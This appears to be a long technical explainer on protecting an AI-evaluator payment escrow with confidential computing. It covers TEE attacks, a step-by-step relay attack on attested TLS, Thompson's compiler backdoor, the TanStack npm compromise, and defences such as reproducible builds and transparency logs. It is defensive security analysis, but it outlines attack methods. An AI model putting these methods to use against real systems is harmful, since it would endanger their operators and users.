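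The problem affects real products. Corgea's *Contrast BadAML injection allows arbitrary code execution* reproduces a security advisory for Contrast, which runs containers in confidential virtual machines. The advisory acknowledges that an attacker who controls the host could exploit the tables, and Contrast's security model assumes such an attacker.

A verifier could require a measurement of the tables, but the tables can differ between server configurations, so the verifier would need an approved value for each configuration. The researchers propose a sandbox that stops code in the tables from accessing encrypted memory, which legitimate code never needed to do in their tests. According to the slides for *BadAML*, the sandbox made each memory access by code in the tables 14.7% slower on Linux and 75.8% slower on Windows, but these accesses are few and mostly happen at start-up. Privasys'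 *ACPI* (2026) proposes a similar check for the Linux kernel.

Unlike the fixes for Fabricked and Mior, this defence can be added without waiting for a chip manufacturer. The sandbox is part of the virtual machine's operating system, so the escrow's developers can add it themselves. Attestation measures that operating system, so the verifier can require the sandbox.

### When does a leak lead to a false decision?

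The escrow mainly needs *integrity*, meaning that nobody can alter the evidence, the judgement or the decision. It needs *secrecy* less. The buyer and supplier can both read the port's register, so an intruder gains nothing by reading the resolver's copy.

The Skyfall attack lets a host read some of a confidential virtual machine's data, but not change anything in the machine. Researchers at ETH Zurich and Google found that if the hypervisor deliberately makes the virtual machine fail to start, some of the machine's saved data remains in the processor's cache, a small store of recently used data, and the hypervisor can recover it. *SKYFALL* traces the leak to the way AMD's processors predict where in the cache to look, which involves a short hash that two different addresses can share.

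For some pipelines, a loss of secrecy alone is serious. A trader who can read an evaluator's verdict on a prediction market before the verdict is released can buy the winning side cheaply. A company that licenses its model's weights also needs to keep them secret, whether or not the verdicts are honest.

Keys are the main exception in the escrow, because a loss of secrecy becomes a loss of integrity. An intruder who reads the resolver's private key can sign false decisions from another computer. The Skyfall team recovered a disk-encryption key from a test virtual machine after changing its kernel to pause while the key was in the processor's registers. They say a real attacker could reach that point by using a known technique to step through the program. A host with such a key might be able to read and edit the resolver's saved records.

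TEE.fail shows the same thing on AMD hardware. Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, running inside a confidential virtual machine with ciphertext hiding enabled. They also attacked Secret, a blockchain that keeps its contracts' data confidential by sharing one master key among SGX machines. They read one machine's private key directly from its protected program and used it to obtain the master key. Protecting Intel's attestation keys alone would not have prevented this attack.

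An escrow operator can reduce the damage by keeping few keys in the resolver's memory and making each one short-lived. If the resolver creates a new key pair for each decision, a thief has to steal the key and use it before that decision is complete. The signer's long-lived key is safer in a hardware security module, out of reach of all these attacks.

### Which fixes have shipped?

AMD treats attacks by a malicious host as flaws and issues updates for them. The dates below for Fabricked come from AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026), and those for the other two come from The Hacker News' report of 13 November 2026.

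| Attack | Update | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricked | Platform firmware for EPYC 9005 | 26 November 2025 |
| Fabricked | Platform firmware for EPYC 7003 | 2 December 2025 |
| Fabricked | Platform firmware for EPYC 8004 and 9004 | 15 December 2025 |
| Skyfall | Processor microcode | 12 August 2026 |
| Skyfall | Platform firmware for server makers | Planned for November 2026 |
| Mior | SEV firmware | 12 August 2026 |
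| Mior | Platform firmware for server makers | Planned for December 2026 |

These are AMD's actual or planned release dates, and a server's owner may get the update much later. AMD supplies platform firmware to server makers, who build it into a BIOS update that each owner has to install. Some servers therefore probably still lacked complete protection against Mior in early December 2026. AMD plans to fix its embedded chips even later.

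The researchers told AMD about Fabricked in August 2025. AMD published its bulletin in April 2026, four months after the last main update, so honest owners had time to install it. Because a dishonest owner can decline to install it, the update protects the buyer only if the verifier also rejects servers that lack it. AMD's bulletin lists the minimum version number to require for each chip family. On the EPYC 9005, for example, the attestation must show version 5 or higher of the SEV-SNP firmware.

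The bulletin is inconsistent about which chips need this. Its summary mentions only some Zen 5 products, but its list of fixes includes the older 7003, 8004 and 9004 families. A cautious verifier should apply the minimum to all of them. Even then, a version number is weak evidence on the 7003 (Milan) family, because an attacker with the chip's original secret can claim any version.

### Are physical attacks out of scope?

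Neither Intel nor AMD promises to protect servers against someone who tampers with the memory connection. Intel (2025) responded to WireTap and a similar attack called Battering RAM by saying that it had described this limit in 2021 and did not plan to list them in the public catalogue of security flaws. Intel takes the same position on newer servers with DDR5 in *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD also says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations, because SEV-SNP does not cover physical attacks. These statements predate DDRop, but the same reasoning would exclude it.

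The policy partly reflects what the manufacturers can fix. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it could not change the memory encryption of existing processors with an update. When a fix is feasible, AMD sometimes releases one even for an attack it considers out of scope. It did so in December 2025, as an extra precaution, for a different physical attack described in its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*.

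Manufacturers argue that servers belong in data centres, where guards, locks and cameras make physical attacks rare. This is a good answer to outside intruders, since somebody who steals a cloud administrator's password from another country can't insert a circuit board. The attackers at LayerZero, Resolv and Bybit all worked remotely with stolen credentials, and such attackers have little reason to attempt anything harder. An up-to-date TEE could still obstruct them, although Fabricked and Mior show that a remote intruder who gains access to the BIOS may not need physical access. Administrators can often replace a BIOS remotely through a server's management controller, as Shen and Qin did in their experiment.

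It is less clear that the *cloud operator's staff* could forge the proof. De Meulemeester and colleagues list rogue technicians, tampering during delivery and orders from law enforcement as ways to get the brief access that DDRop requires. But the attacker must also control that server's software. At a large cloud company, different people may replace memory modules and administer hypervisors, so two employees might have to cooperate. The company would also risk its whole business if customers learned that it had helped to forge a $1 million payment.

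Data-centre security does almost nothing against a pipeline operator who owns the server, because the operator can install an interposer with unlimited time and no guard to avoid. An operator who secretly shares the supplier's profits could secure a $1 million payment with $159 of parts and some specialist labour, then use the same server to falsify others. Chuang and colleagues describe this mismatch in blockchain networks that accept a computer from anyone, anywhere, as long as its attestation is valid. The networks adopted TEEs to avoid having to trust the operator, but the manufacturers assume the operator is trustworthy.

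An operator who rents the escrow's server from a reputable cloud could still run all the genuine work there and produce the one false attestation on a second server at home. A verifier that accepts any up-to-date Intel processor would accept it. Intel advises customers to find out what physical protection a server has, and Chuang and colleagues recommend accepting only listed processors in known, secure locations. Such a list, backed by a signed statement from the hardware's custodian, would force the operator to attack a server that someone else guards. The escrow could also require agreement between machines with different manufacturers' chips, so that one kind of forgery would not be enough.

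## Does a valid proof show which machine is answering?

Even if the evaluator's attestation is authentic, with a genuine chip, a safe key and matching measurements, the resolver still has to establish that its encrypted connection ends at that chip. It may also need to know whose building the chip is in. The report can be entirely accurate even when the connection ends at another machine or the chip is in the wrong building.

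### How attested TLS works

The resolver contacts a remote evaluator over *TLS*, the protocol that encrypts most internet traffic. The two computers begin with a *handshake*, in which they agree on a secret that nobody listening can work out. A toy version uses remainders after division by 23. The resolver picks the number 6 and sends the remainder of 5⁶, which is 8. The evaluator picks 15 and sends the remainder of 5¹⁵, which is 19. The resolver then raises 19 to the power 6, the evaluator raises 8 to the power 15, and both get a remainder of 2, which is the shared secret. With the very large numbers used in practice, someone who saw only the two remainders sent couldn't find the secret. The computers derive their encryption keys from it.

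An attacker between the resolver and the evaluator can make a separate agreement with each. If the attacker picks 13 and sends 21 in both directions, the resolver gets 18 and the evaluator gets 7, and the attacker can calculate both. To prevent this, the evaluator signs the handshake messages with a private key and presents a certificate for the matching public key.

An ordinary certificate ties that key to a network name, such as a web address. Mihalcea (2026) points out in *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation* that this gives no assurance about the software and hardware behind the name. *Attested TLS* adds that assurance by putting an attestation report, with a hash of the server's public key, into the certificate. In *TLS and TEEs*, Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina describe their version at Cocos AI, a platform for running AI workloads in confidential virtual machines.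 When a client connects, the server creates a new key pair and hashes the public key together with a nonce from the client's first message.

### A relay attack on the evaluator

An attacker between the resolver and an evaluator built this way could proceed as follows:

1. The resolver opens a connection and sends a nonce, which the attacker forwards to the genuine evaluator.
2. The evaluator creates its key pair, obtains a report from the processor and returns its certificate.
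3. The attacker obtains the temporary private key that the evaluator created for this session. This requires some other weakness, because the TEE is supposed to keep the key secret.
4. The attacker completes the handshake with the resolver, signing with the stolen key.
5. The resolver checks the report. The hardware, measurements, nonce and public key are all correct, so it sends the shipping documents to the attacker's machine, which replies that the goods have arrived.

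The attestation report accurately describes the evaluator's program and public key, but it isn't tied to the secret that encrypts the session. The report would be identical whether the resolver shared the secret 2 with the evaluator or the secret 18 with an attacker.

### The formal analysis of 2026

In *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026) examined seven ways to fill the report's free field when attestation happens during the handshake. Four use a single value: the random number in the client's first TLS message, a separate attestation nonce, the server's public key, or the *early exporter*, which both sides calculate from the client's first message. The other three combine the attestation nonce with the early exporter, with the public key, or with both.

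They used ProVerif, a program that treats encryption as unbreakable and explores what an attacker could do by intercepting, replaying and recombining messages. The property they tested is that if a client and a server use the same report, they must also hold the same secret. They defined three levels of it, according to which secret has to match:

- *Level 1* is the shared secret from the start of the handshake, the 2 in the toy example.
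- *Level 2* is the key that encrypts the client's part of the remaining handshake.
- *Level 3* is the key that encrypts the client's actual data, such as the shipping documents.

Each level implies the ones below it. In March, Sardar (2026) reported in *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems* that none of the methods tested so far had reached even level 1. In the later *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) describe all seven as provably insecure.

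Including only a nonce, the client's random number, in the report is the weakest choice. In the attack Sardar and colleagues outline, the attacker forwards the nonce to a genuine machine and passes back the resulting report, without stealing a key. Including the early exporter adds little, because anyone who has seen the client's first message can usually calculate it. Including the public key is better, but only while the matching private key stays secret.

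Meta's Private Processing, which runs AI features for WhatsApp, relied on the client's random number. Cocos AI, Edgeless Systems' Contrast and a prototype from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, combined the attestation nonce with the public key. Trail of Bits had reviewed Meta's system without finding the relay attack. According to Sardar, that review did not use formal methods.

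### How much does the stolen key matter?

The flaw in Cocos AI is catalogued publicly as software vulnerability CVE-2026-33697. NVD's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, published on 26 March 2026, lists versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 as affected, on both Intel and AMD processors. According to the entry, an attacker must first extract the temporary key, for instance through physical access to the server or a side channel (a leak through timing or other physical traces).

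The flaw scored 7.5 out of 10 for severity, compared with 5.9 for Fabricked. Sardar and colleagues conclude that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in confidential computing. Comparing the two scores exaggerates the danger, because an attacker may well need something like Fabricked to get the key. Cocos AI also creates a new key for every connection, so the attacker has to extract it before the client times out. The risk is greater where a server receives a long-lived key from outside or many servers share one, because a single leak then exposes many sessions.

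At a March meeting, recorded in IETF's *SEAT Working Group meeting*, Mihalcea asked why the analysis assumed that this key would leak and not another. An attacker who can read everything in the TEE could also take the session's secret, and changing what the report contains would not help then. Sardar replied that a key can leak briefly or through a fault in the process that supplies it. A better link between report and session is therefore most useful when the attacker has only the signing key. In *Why Your RA-TLS Private Key Is the Weakest Link*, Kolga and Albers (2026) propose protecting the key itself with a small program that runs inside the virtual machine and has more privileges than the operating system.

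### How the vendors responded

Cocos AI acknowledged the problem in February. Miladinovic and colleagues maintain that their protocol is secure if the private key never leaves the TEE, but accept that a design shouldn't rely on a single assumption. According to Cocos AI's *Beyond the Identity Crisis*, version 0.9.0 mitigates the flaw by separating the exchange of attestation evidence from the handshake. In August the company published two more critical advisories about attesting during the handshake. One covered a flaw that let the software accept AMD reports with an empty free field, even though nothing tied those reports to a key or a nonce.

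Edgeless Systems published an advisory in July. OffSeq's *Contrast before 1.16.0 is susceptible to remote attestation relay attacks* (2026) explains that earlier versions accepted a valid report with the right measurements from any machine. An attacker who could intercept the traffic and extract secrets from one TEE machine of their own could therefore impersonate a Contrast server. This suggests that version 1.16.0 limits which machines a customer accepts. Sardar and colleagues still listed Contrast as vulnerable in September. Both accounts may be right, since a list of trusted machines makes the attack harder but doesn't tie a report to a session.

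Meta does not appear to have replied publicly, but it seems to have changed its design. The August version of *Intra-handshake Attestation Considered Harmful* lists Meta under the random-number method, while the September version lists an "updated spec" that combines a nonce with the public key. Sardar and colleagues consider that design vulnerable too. The consortium archived its prototype in July. In September, Privasys moved to attestation after the handshake.

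### Attesting after the handshake

Sardar and his co-authors want the server to finish the handshake before attesting. Both sides can then calculate an *exporter*, a value derived from the session's secrets, and the server includes it in the report. In the toy example, the genuine evaluator shares the 7 with the attacker, so its report would contain a value derived from 7. The resolver checks for a value derived from 18, so it would reject the report. Stealing the evaluator's signing key wouldn't change this, because the approved program reports only on its own sessions.

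In *Remote Attestation with Exported Authenticators*, Sardar, Fossati and colleagues (2026) propose a protocol based on an existing standard for proving identity over an open TLS connection. Sardar has thus criticised one approach and co-written its rival, though ProVerif's results don't depend on who runs it. He and his colleagues also designed a fix within the handshake that reaches level 2. They believe that a fix within the handshake can't reach level 3, because the keys for the actual data depend on messages that the server hasn't yet sent when it attests.

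Attesting afterwards has drawbacks. Rosomakho (2026), who co-chairs the responsible working group but wrote in a personal capacity, objected that every application protocol would need its own way to carry the attestation. He also noted that a delay after a connection opens can disrupt live services more than a slower start. He suggested a gate that checks the attestation after the handshake and blocks all application data until the check passes. This would also address Paul Wouters's concern, recorded in the IETF's *SEAT* minutes, that a program might start using the connection before the check is complete.

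These drawbacks are minor for the escrow, because one developer can write the software at both ends and a second's delay is harmless. The resolver should send no documents and accept no judgement until the evaluator's report has passed. It should also open a new connection for each shipment. Jonathan Hoyland warned at the March meeting that if a server attests twice over the same connection, the underlying standard doesn't guarantee that both reports come from the same device.

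The evaluator could also use a second attested key to sign its judgement together with hashes of the documents and prompt, as the resolver does for its decisions. An attacker with only the TLS key could then read or block the exchange but not change the answer.

No finished standard exists for any of this. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) set up a working group called SEAT to develop one. The charter in IETF's *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)* calls for a description of use cases and then a protocol, which may not alter TLS's existing messages or the way it derives keys. In late October 2026, the group had adopted only the use cases document, according to the IETF's list. The proposals for attesting during and after the handshake were still individual drafts, last revised in September.

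### Whose building is the machine in?

A processor's report normally identifies the chip and its software, but not who has *custody* of the machine, meaning physical control of it. Even a report that is correctly tied to the session can therefore come from a server in the operator's garage. In slides from February, Usama and Peg (2026) describe a related *diversion* attack, in which an attacker can send the client to a different data centre if the report doesn't cover the server's network name.

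*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a June 2026 post on the Ethereum Research forum, compares what the three largest cloud providers offer. Its author works at Ritual, which is building a blockchain that uses TEEs, and acknowledges that the same problems apply there.

| Service | Signed proof that the provider hosts the machine | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud confidential virtual machines | No | The report looks the same from any building |
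| Google Confidential Space | Yes, a token signed by Google | It runs only containers |
| Azure confidential virtual machines | Yes, through a virtual TPM that Microsoft certifies | On Intel, the launch measurement covers Microsoft's software, not the customer's operating system |
| AWS Nitro Enclaves | Yes, in the attestation itself | Amazon vouches for everything, and the memory isn't encrypted |

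Google publishes the firmware that its virtual machines start with and signs the firmware's measurements. A customer can therefore confirm that a machine started with Google's firmware, but not that the machine is Google's, because someone could download the firmware and run it on a server at home. The post's author describes doing this in a basement. In June, Google was reportedly working on a way to link attestation reports to its own machines.

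Azure's virtual TPM, the simulated security chip that records the customer's software, has a certificate leading back to Microsoft. This shows that the machine runs in Azure, but the verifier has to check two chains of certificates and confirm that they belong to the same machine. Nitro is much simpler. The verifier checks one document and one chain of signatures leading to Amazon, and even a smart contract can do this.

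A provider's signature protects customers against outsiders and against a pipeline operator with a server at home, but not against the provider itself. Dionna Glaze, who worked on this firmware at Google until 2025, explains in *Move fast, make shit* that a cloud company decides where each job runs. A company that had extracted one machine's secrets could send a chosen customer's jobs to that machine. Glaze adds, in a passage quoted in the Ethereum Research post, that one whistleblower could ruin a company that robbed its customers. That deterrent is weaker when a government orders the company to cooperate in secret.

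### Endorsing a particular machine

Intel's *Platform Ownership Endorsement* would let any hosting company vouch for its own servers. Each Intel quote already contains an identifier for the machine that produced it. The hosting company signs a statement that it controls the machine with that identifier, and the verifier checks that the statement and the quote contain the same identifier. A quote from an operator's home server would contain an identifier that no reputable host had endorsed. If someone steals a server's keys, a factory reset gives the machine a new identifier, and endorsements of the old one no longer apply.

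Intel has published the specification, but according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* it had not shipped the tools by June 2026. Until Intel builds hosts' statements into the quote, hosts would also have to distribute them separately, which gives hosts a reason to wait. AMD had announced no equivalent. Even when the tools arrive, an operator who owns a server will be able to endorse it, so the resolver will need a list of hosts whose endorsements it accepts.

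*Proof of Cloud* is an effort by several blockchain projects, including Secret, NEAR, Oasis and Nillion, to cover cases where the host can't or won't sign. At the first level, people inspect a particular machine and confirm that a known provider controls it. This level was operating in June, and a website accepted reports for checking. But users couldn't yet search the public register of approved machines, and the projects had not deployed the planned cryptographic checks and continuous monitoring. Inspecting machines one at a time would be slow for a large network, though an escrow with three evaluators could manage it.

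One reader of the Ethereum Research post objected that its advice amounts to trusting Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The author replied that their guarded buildings close the physical gap today, but conceded that the risk from governments remains. The escrow can reduce its dependence on any one company by running the same evaluator with several hosts, preferably in different countries, and holding the payment if the answers differ. One honest host is enough to expose a false judgement if the evaluator always gives the same answer for the same documents. However, adding hosts makes a pipeline less secure if it has to keep its evidence secret, because the evidence could leak from any of them.

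## How can outsiders know what an approved binary contains?

A signer can use attestation to check that the escrow's resolver has an approved measurement, but a measurement is a hash, which doesn't show what the program does. Programmers write *source code*, which people can read, and a *compiler* translates it into the *binary* that the processor runs. Suppose an auditor reads the resolver's source code and finds nothing wrong. The developer then compiles it on a build server and publishes the binary's hash as the reference value. If an intruder on that server has added an instruction to accept any arrival date from one supplier, the published hash is that of the altered binary, so every attestation will match it and the source code will still look clean.

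An auditor could detect a binary that doesn't match its source code by compiling the same code and comparing hashes. That works only if two untampered builds produce exactly the same binary, and often they don't.

### What counts as reproducible

According to Reproducible Builds' *Definitions*, a build is reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and build instructions can recreate the specified files bit for bit. The software's authors or distributors decide which files must match and which features of the environment matter, such as the compiler version. The files that must match don't usually include by-products such as build logs.

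For the escrow, the specified file should be the complete image of the resolver's confidential virtual machine, including its firmware and operating system, because the measurements cover those too. The auditor can then build the image, calculate the measurements a genuine server should report, and compare them with the developer's reference values.

### Why honest builds differ

A build can pick up details of the computer and the moment it runs on. Most of them have a standard remedy:

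| What varies | How it gets into the binary | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Time | The build tool inserts the current date | Use a fixed date, often that of the last change to the source code |
| File order | Two disks list the same files in different orders | Sort the files by name |
| Build path | The compiler records the folder it worked in | Build in a standard folder, or remove the path |
| Compiler version | A newer compiler arranges the instructions differently | Record the exact version and use it for every rebuild |
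| Randomness | A tool creates a random identifier | Fix the starting value, or calculate the identifier from the source code |

Holger Levsen, who has worked on the problem since 2014, ranks timestamps first among the causes of differences between builds, and build paths second. In the slides for *reproduce.debian.net* (Levsen, 2026), he adds that there might be backdoors among the remaining causes. Developers try to remove even harmless differences because a malicious change could go unnoticed in any that remain.

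Some causes of mismatches are harder to find. Reproducible Builds' May 2026 report describes a case involving grep, a text-search program. One rebuilding service reproduced the published binary and another didn't, because the build downloaded translations from the internet and they had changed in between. The remedy is to store a copy of everything the build downloads and check its hash.

Digital signatures inside a file also vary, because signing normally uses a fresh random number. The same report mentions a warning from the security researcher David A. Wheeler that careless ways of making signatures repeatable can reveal the private key. The Schnorr formula, s = r + c × key, shows how. If a developer fixes r and signs two different messages, subtracting one signature from the other gives

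s₁ − s₂ = (c₁ − c₂) × key.

Everything in this equation except the key is public, so anyone can calculate the key. It is safer to leave the signature out of the comparison by storing it in a separate file.

### Five rebuilders and one build server

A *rebuilder* is an independent party that repeats published builds and reports whether the results match. The official build server for Debian, a widely used version of Linux, records which versions of the compiler and libraries it used for each package. Levsen explains that a rebuilder installs the same versions, builds the package and compares the result with the file that Debian distributes.

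Suppose an intruder alters the escrow's resolver binary on the official build server, and the altered binary's published hash begins with e7b3. Five organisations rebuild the resolver on their own machines, and all of them get a hash that begins with 41ac. Either the official server made a different program, or the same fault affected all five organisations. The first is much more likely, so the verifier should reject e7b3 until somebody finds the cause.

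If four rebuilders had matched the official hash and a fifth had not, the fifth would probably be misconfigured or compromised. Someone should still investigate, because the other four could share a fault that the fifth does not have.

Users also need software that acts on the results. *Reproducible Builds for Quantum Computing* (2025) argues that reproducible builds bring users no benefit until independent parties check them and installation programs warn about or block mismatched packages. It finds very few such checkers. In *repro-threshold v0.1.0 released*, kpcyrd (2025) announced an experimental tool that blocks unconfirmed packages on Debian. The user lists trusted rebuilders and chooses how many must confirm a package before the computer installs it. If the user requires four of five, an intruder on the build server would also have to corrupt four rebuilders, but two rebuilders going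 offline could hold up every update.

Debian runs two kinds of test, and only the newer one can expose a compromised build server. The older kind builds a package twice in deliberately different environments to find out what makes it vary. It doesn't check the file that users download, so it would miss an intruder's changes there. The newer service that Levsen describes rebuilds the files that users download.

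### How much software can people reproduce?

In May 2026, Levsen reported that rebuilders could reproduce 97.2% of the packages Debian distributes for ordinary 64-bit PCs and servers in its next release, forky. The same month, the Debian Release Team announced in *bits from the release team* (2026) that the project's software would keep new packages out of that release if rebuilders could not reproduce them. The software also blocks packages that used to be reproducible and no longer are. Debian (2026) allows exceptions, and the many older packages that have never been reproducible can stay for now.

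Even at a rate of 97.2%, a server is likely to include some unreproducible packages because it runs so many. If a developer picked 100 packages at random, the chance that all of them were reproducible would be 0.972¹⁰⁰, or about 6%. The developer can still copy an unreproducible package into the resolver's image, and everyone who does the same will get the same measurement, but they will have confirmed only that they used the same file, without learning what it contains. It is better to choose packages that rebuilders have already confirmed. That may be difficult for urgent fixes, since Levsen's figure for security updates to the current stable release was only 82.7%, although 15 source packages accounted for all the failures.

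An evaluator is harder to rebuild than a resolver, because much AI software is written in Python. In *No Snake Oil*, Dietrich, White and colleagues (2026) ran two automated rebuilding tools on 10,449 popular releases from PyPI, the main public library of Python packages. One tool produced a package for 68.0% of the releases, but only 15.4% of those packages were identical to the published ones. The other produced a package for 56.5%, of which 19.1% were identical.

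Most of the differences came from descriptive files, such as one that names the tool that made the package. Each package also lists hashes of its own files, so changing a line in one file causes a second mismatch in that list. Dietrich and colleagues wrote a program that uses explicit rules to ignore such differences and records which rules it applied. Among rebuilds whose source code matched, it accepted 60.2% for one tool and 78.9% for the other.

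That is useful to someone looking for malware on PyPI but less useful for attestation, where any difference, harmless or malicious, changes the measurement. The escrow's developer can avoid the problem by compiling each Python package from source in a fixed environment instead of using the published copy. The auditor then has to reproduce only the developer's build. Packages with compiled parts, which many AI programs need to use a GPU, take more work, and neither tool covered them.

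Reproducible Builds' February 2026 report gives figures for two other kinds of software. For Nix, a system that describes every input to a build precisely, Malka and Engelen cite a reproducibility rate above 90% across more than 80,000 packages. Oreofe Solarin studied 2,000 projects with a Dockerfile, a file of instructions for building a container. Of these, 56% produced a working container, and 2.7% of those were reproducible without changes. Changing the build settings raised that to about 21%. Since many confidential virtual machines run containers, the team behind an escrow should not assume that an ordinary Dockerfile will give the auditor a matching hash.

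### A compiler that hides its own attack

All five rebuilders could get the same hash and still produce a malicious resolver if they used the same corrupted compiler. Paul Karger and Roger Schell described this danger in 1974, in a security evaluation for the US Air Force. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, made it famous in his 1984 lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust".

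The attack works because developers usually compile a new version of a compiler with the previous one. An attacker adds two hidden rules to the compiler's binary. One inserts a backdoor when the binary compiles the target, for example the escrow's resolver. The other inserts both rules when the binary compiles a new version of the compiler. The attacker can then leave the compiler's source code clean, because the corrupted binary will pass the rules to its successors. An auditor who reads the source code of the resolver and the compiler will find neither the backdoor nor the rules.

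Attackers have used a cruder form of this. *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) mentions a virus discovered that year that infected the compiler for the Delphi programming language and, through it, every program it compiled.

Wheeler's dissertation sets out a test called *diverse double-compiling*, an idea first posted by Henry Spencer. It requires a second compiler that does not contain the same attack. Call the suspect compiler A, its published source code S, and the second compiler T. In the simplest case, where A's developers say they compiled it from S with an earlier copy of itself, the test has three steps:

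1. Compile S with T. The result, B, should behave exactly as S specifies. Its bytes will differ from A's, because T translates source code in its own way.
2. Compile S again, this time with B, to get C.
3. Compare C with A, bit for bit.

If A contains no hidden rules, A and B are two versions of the same program. Given the same input, they should produce the same output, so C should be identical to A. If A does contain hidden rules, C will lack them and the comparison will fail.

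The method works only if the compiler is deterministic, meaning it always gives the same output for the same input. Wheeler proved the method sound under stated assumptions and tried it on four compilers, including the industrial-scale GCC. One was a small, deliberately corrupted compiler, and the test detected the corruption. A mismatch doesn't always mean tampering, since ordinary compiler bugs can also cause one.

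An attacker could respond by corrupting T in the same way, so auditors should pick a compiler with a very different history. They can also build one by *bootstrapping*, which starts with a program small enough for a person to read in full. They use that program to build a simple compiler, use that compiler to build a more capable one, and continue until they can compile GCC.

Laurent Huberdeau's pnut, which Reproducible Builds covered in February, is a C compiler that can start from readable source files and any standard *shell*, the program that runs typed commands on Unix-like systems. It can then compile itself and a larger compiler called TCC. The shell is also a compiled binary, but many unrelated shells exist. An auditor can repeat the process with several and compare the results, so an attacker would have to corrupt all of them in compatible ways to avoid detection. The operating system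 and processor must still be trustworthy.

A full bootstrap would probably be excessive for a $1 million escrow if the developer uses a common compiler that others have already checked. It would be reasonable to ask at least one of the five rebuilders to use a compiler built independently of the official one.

### TanStack: valid provenance on malicious packages

A developer can publish *provenance*, a signed record of which build system made a file and from which source. Checking provenance takes much less effort than repeating the build, because the user only verifies a signature and reads the record.

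On 11 May 2026, attackers published malicious packages with valid provenance. They targeted TanStack, a collection of JavaScript libraries for building websites, distributed through the public registry npm. One TanStack package has more than 12 million downloads a week, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages*. Between about 19:20 and 19:26 UTC, the attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages. OSV's security advisory *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026) explains that anyone who installed one also ran a program that collected cloud passwords, GitHub credentials and login keys. The Resolv attackers had used the same kind of credentials to reach Resolv's signing key.

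The worm spread to more than 170 packages, including a Python library from the AI company Mistral. An escrow whose evaluator used Mistral's models could therefore have been exposed even if it didn't use TanStack.

The SLSA project, which sets levels of assurance for software builds, published its own analysis of the attack. Three protections failed in turn:

1. TanStack's automatic checks ran code that an outsider had proposed, and gave it the project's own privileges.
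2. That code left malicious files in a *cache*, a store of downloaded components that different build jobs shared. The official release job later loaded them.
3. The malicious files took a temporary login credential from the build machine's memory and used it to publish the packages directly.

The provenance correctly listed TanStack's repository, release job and main branch. A user who checked all three would have accepted the packages, because the attackers had taken over the genuine build process.

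Users and vendors disagreed about the packages' level of assurance. StepSecurity, a security company, said that they carried provenance at SLSA's Build Level 3. The SLSA project replies that npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2, which requires a hosted build service to sign the record. Level 3 also requires that one build be unable to put files in another's cache, change a later build's environment or reach the service's secrets, all of which the attackers did. The project has an interest in defending its standard, but its reading is convincing. It acknowledges that a Level 3 service can still faithfully build malicious source code, and says that the unsafe setting that started the attack is outside the standard's scope.

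Even Level 2 helps against impostors, because an attacker who uploads a lookalike package from another repository can't obtain provenance that names the real repository.

### Would an independent rebuild have caught it?

A clean rebuild would very probably have exposed the compromised TanStack packages. They contained a 2.3-megabyte program and a reference to an extra component, neither of which was in TanStack's official source code. Rebuilders would have started from that source code without the poisoned cache, so their packages would have contained neither. SLSA reaches the same conclusion, provided the builds are reproducible. Without reproducible builds, an automatic hash comparison would have reported mismatches for both good and bad versions, but a person comparing the contents would almost certainly have noticed a file that large.

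Timing is a bigger problem. The attackers finished publishing within six minutes, and many companies install new versions automatically. A rebuild would have protected only users whose software waited for the result. The escrow's resolver could wait a few hours with almost no downside.

Rebuilders also have to avoid using the same compromised inputs as the original build. If TanStack's records had listed the poisoned files as ordinary inputs, a rebuilder who loaded them might have reproduced the malware and reported a match. Rebuilders should fetch components from their original publishers and check them against hashes that the developers recorded before the release. If an attacker has corrupted a component at its source, the rebuild will still match, and somebody will have to find the problem by reading the code.

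Provenance can help rebuilders find the right source code, but not always. Dietrich and colleagues describe version 1.5.2 of the Python package freezegun, whose provenance pointed to the source revision that triggered the release. The version number changed only in the next revision, so one of their tools followed the provenance and built version 1.5.1.

Developers can also make provenance harder to falsify by running the build inside a TEE. Reproducible Builds' May report describes Kettle, by Arko and Asad, which lists the source code, components and tools in a document. Kettle puts the document's hash in the free field of an attestation report, which is signed by the processor rather than by the company that runs the build service. This protects the build from an intruder on the host, but it relies on the same hardware that researchers have attacked with cheap interposers. If a poisoned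 component entered the build, Kettle would record it accurately, but the resulting binary would still be malicious.

Ron and Monperrus avoid special hardware by running the compiler in a *zero-knowledge virtual machine*, which produces a mathematical proof that a particular compiler turned particular source code into a particular binary. A user can check the proof without repeating the build. The proof doesn't rule out Thompson's attack, because a build with a corrupted compiler would also produce a valid proof.

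### A special version for one victim

An attacker can evade rebuilders by sending the malicious binary to only one victim. Suppose an intruder has stolen the key the developer uses to sign resolver releases. The intruder can send an altered version with a valid signature to the server handling the $1 million shipment, while everyone else, including the five rebuilders, receives the genuine version.

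A public *append-only log* makes this much harder to hide. The developer adds the hash of every release to the log, and the verifier refuses any binary whose hash isn't there. The intruder then has to add the altered binary's hash to the log. The developer can notice a release it didn't make, and the rebuilders can report that no published source code produces that binary.

The verifier can check that a release is in the log without downloading the whole log. Suppose the log has four entries, with hashes h₁ to h₄. The log's operator hashes h₁ and h₂ together to get a, h₃ and h₄ to get b, and then a and b to get the *root*, which the operator signs. To prove that the third release is in the log, the operator sends h₄ and a. The verifier hashes h₃ with h₄ to get b, hashes a with b, and checks that the result equals the signed root. For a log of a million entries, the proof needs only about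 20 hashes.

Changing or deleting an old entry would change the root. Anyone who has kept an earlier root can request a short proof that the current log still begins with the same entries.

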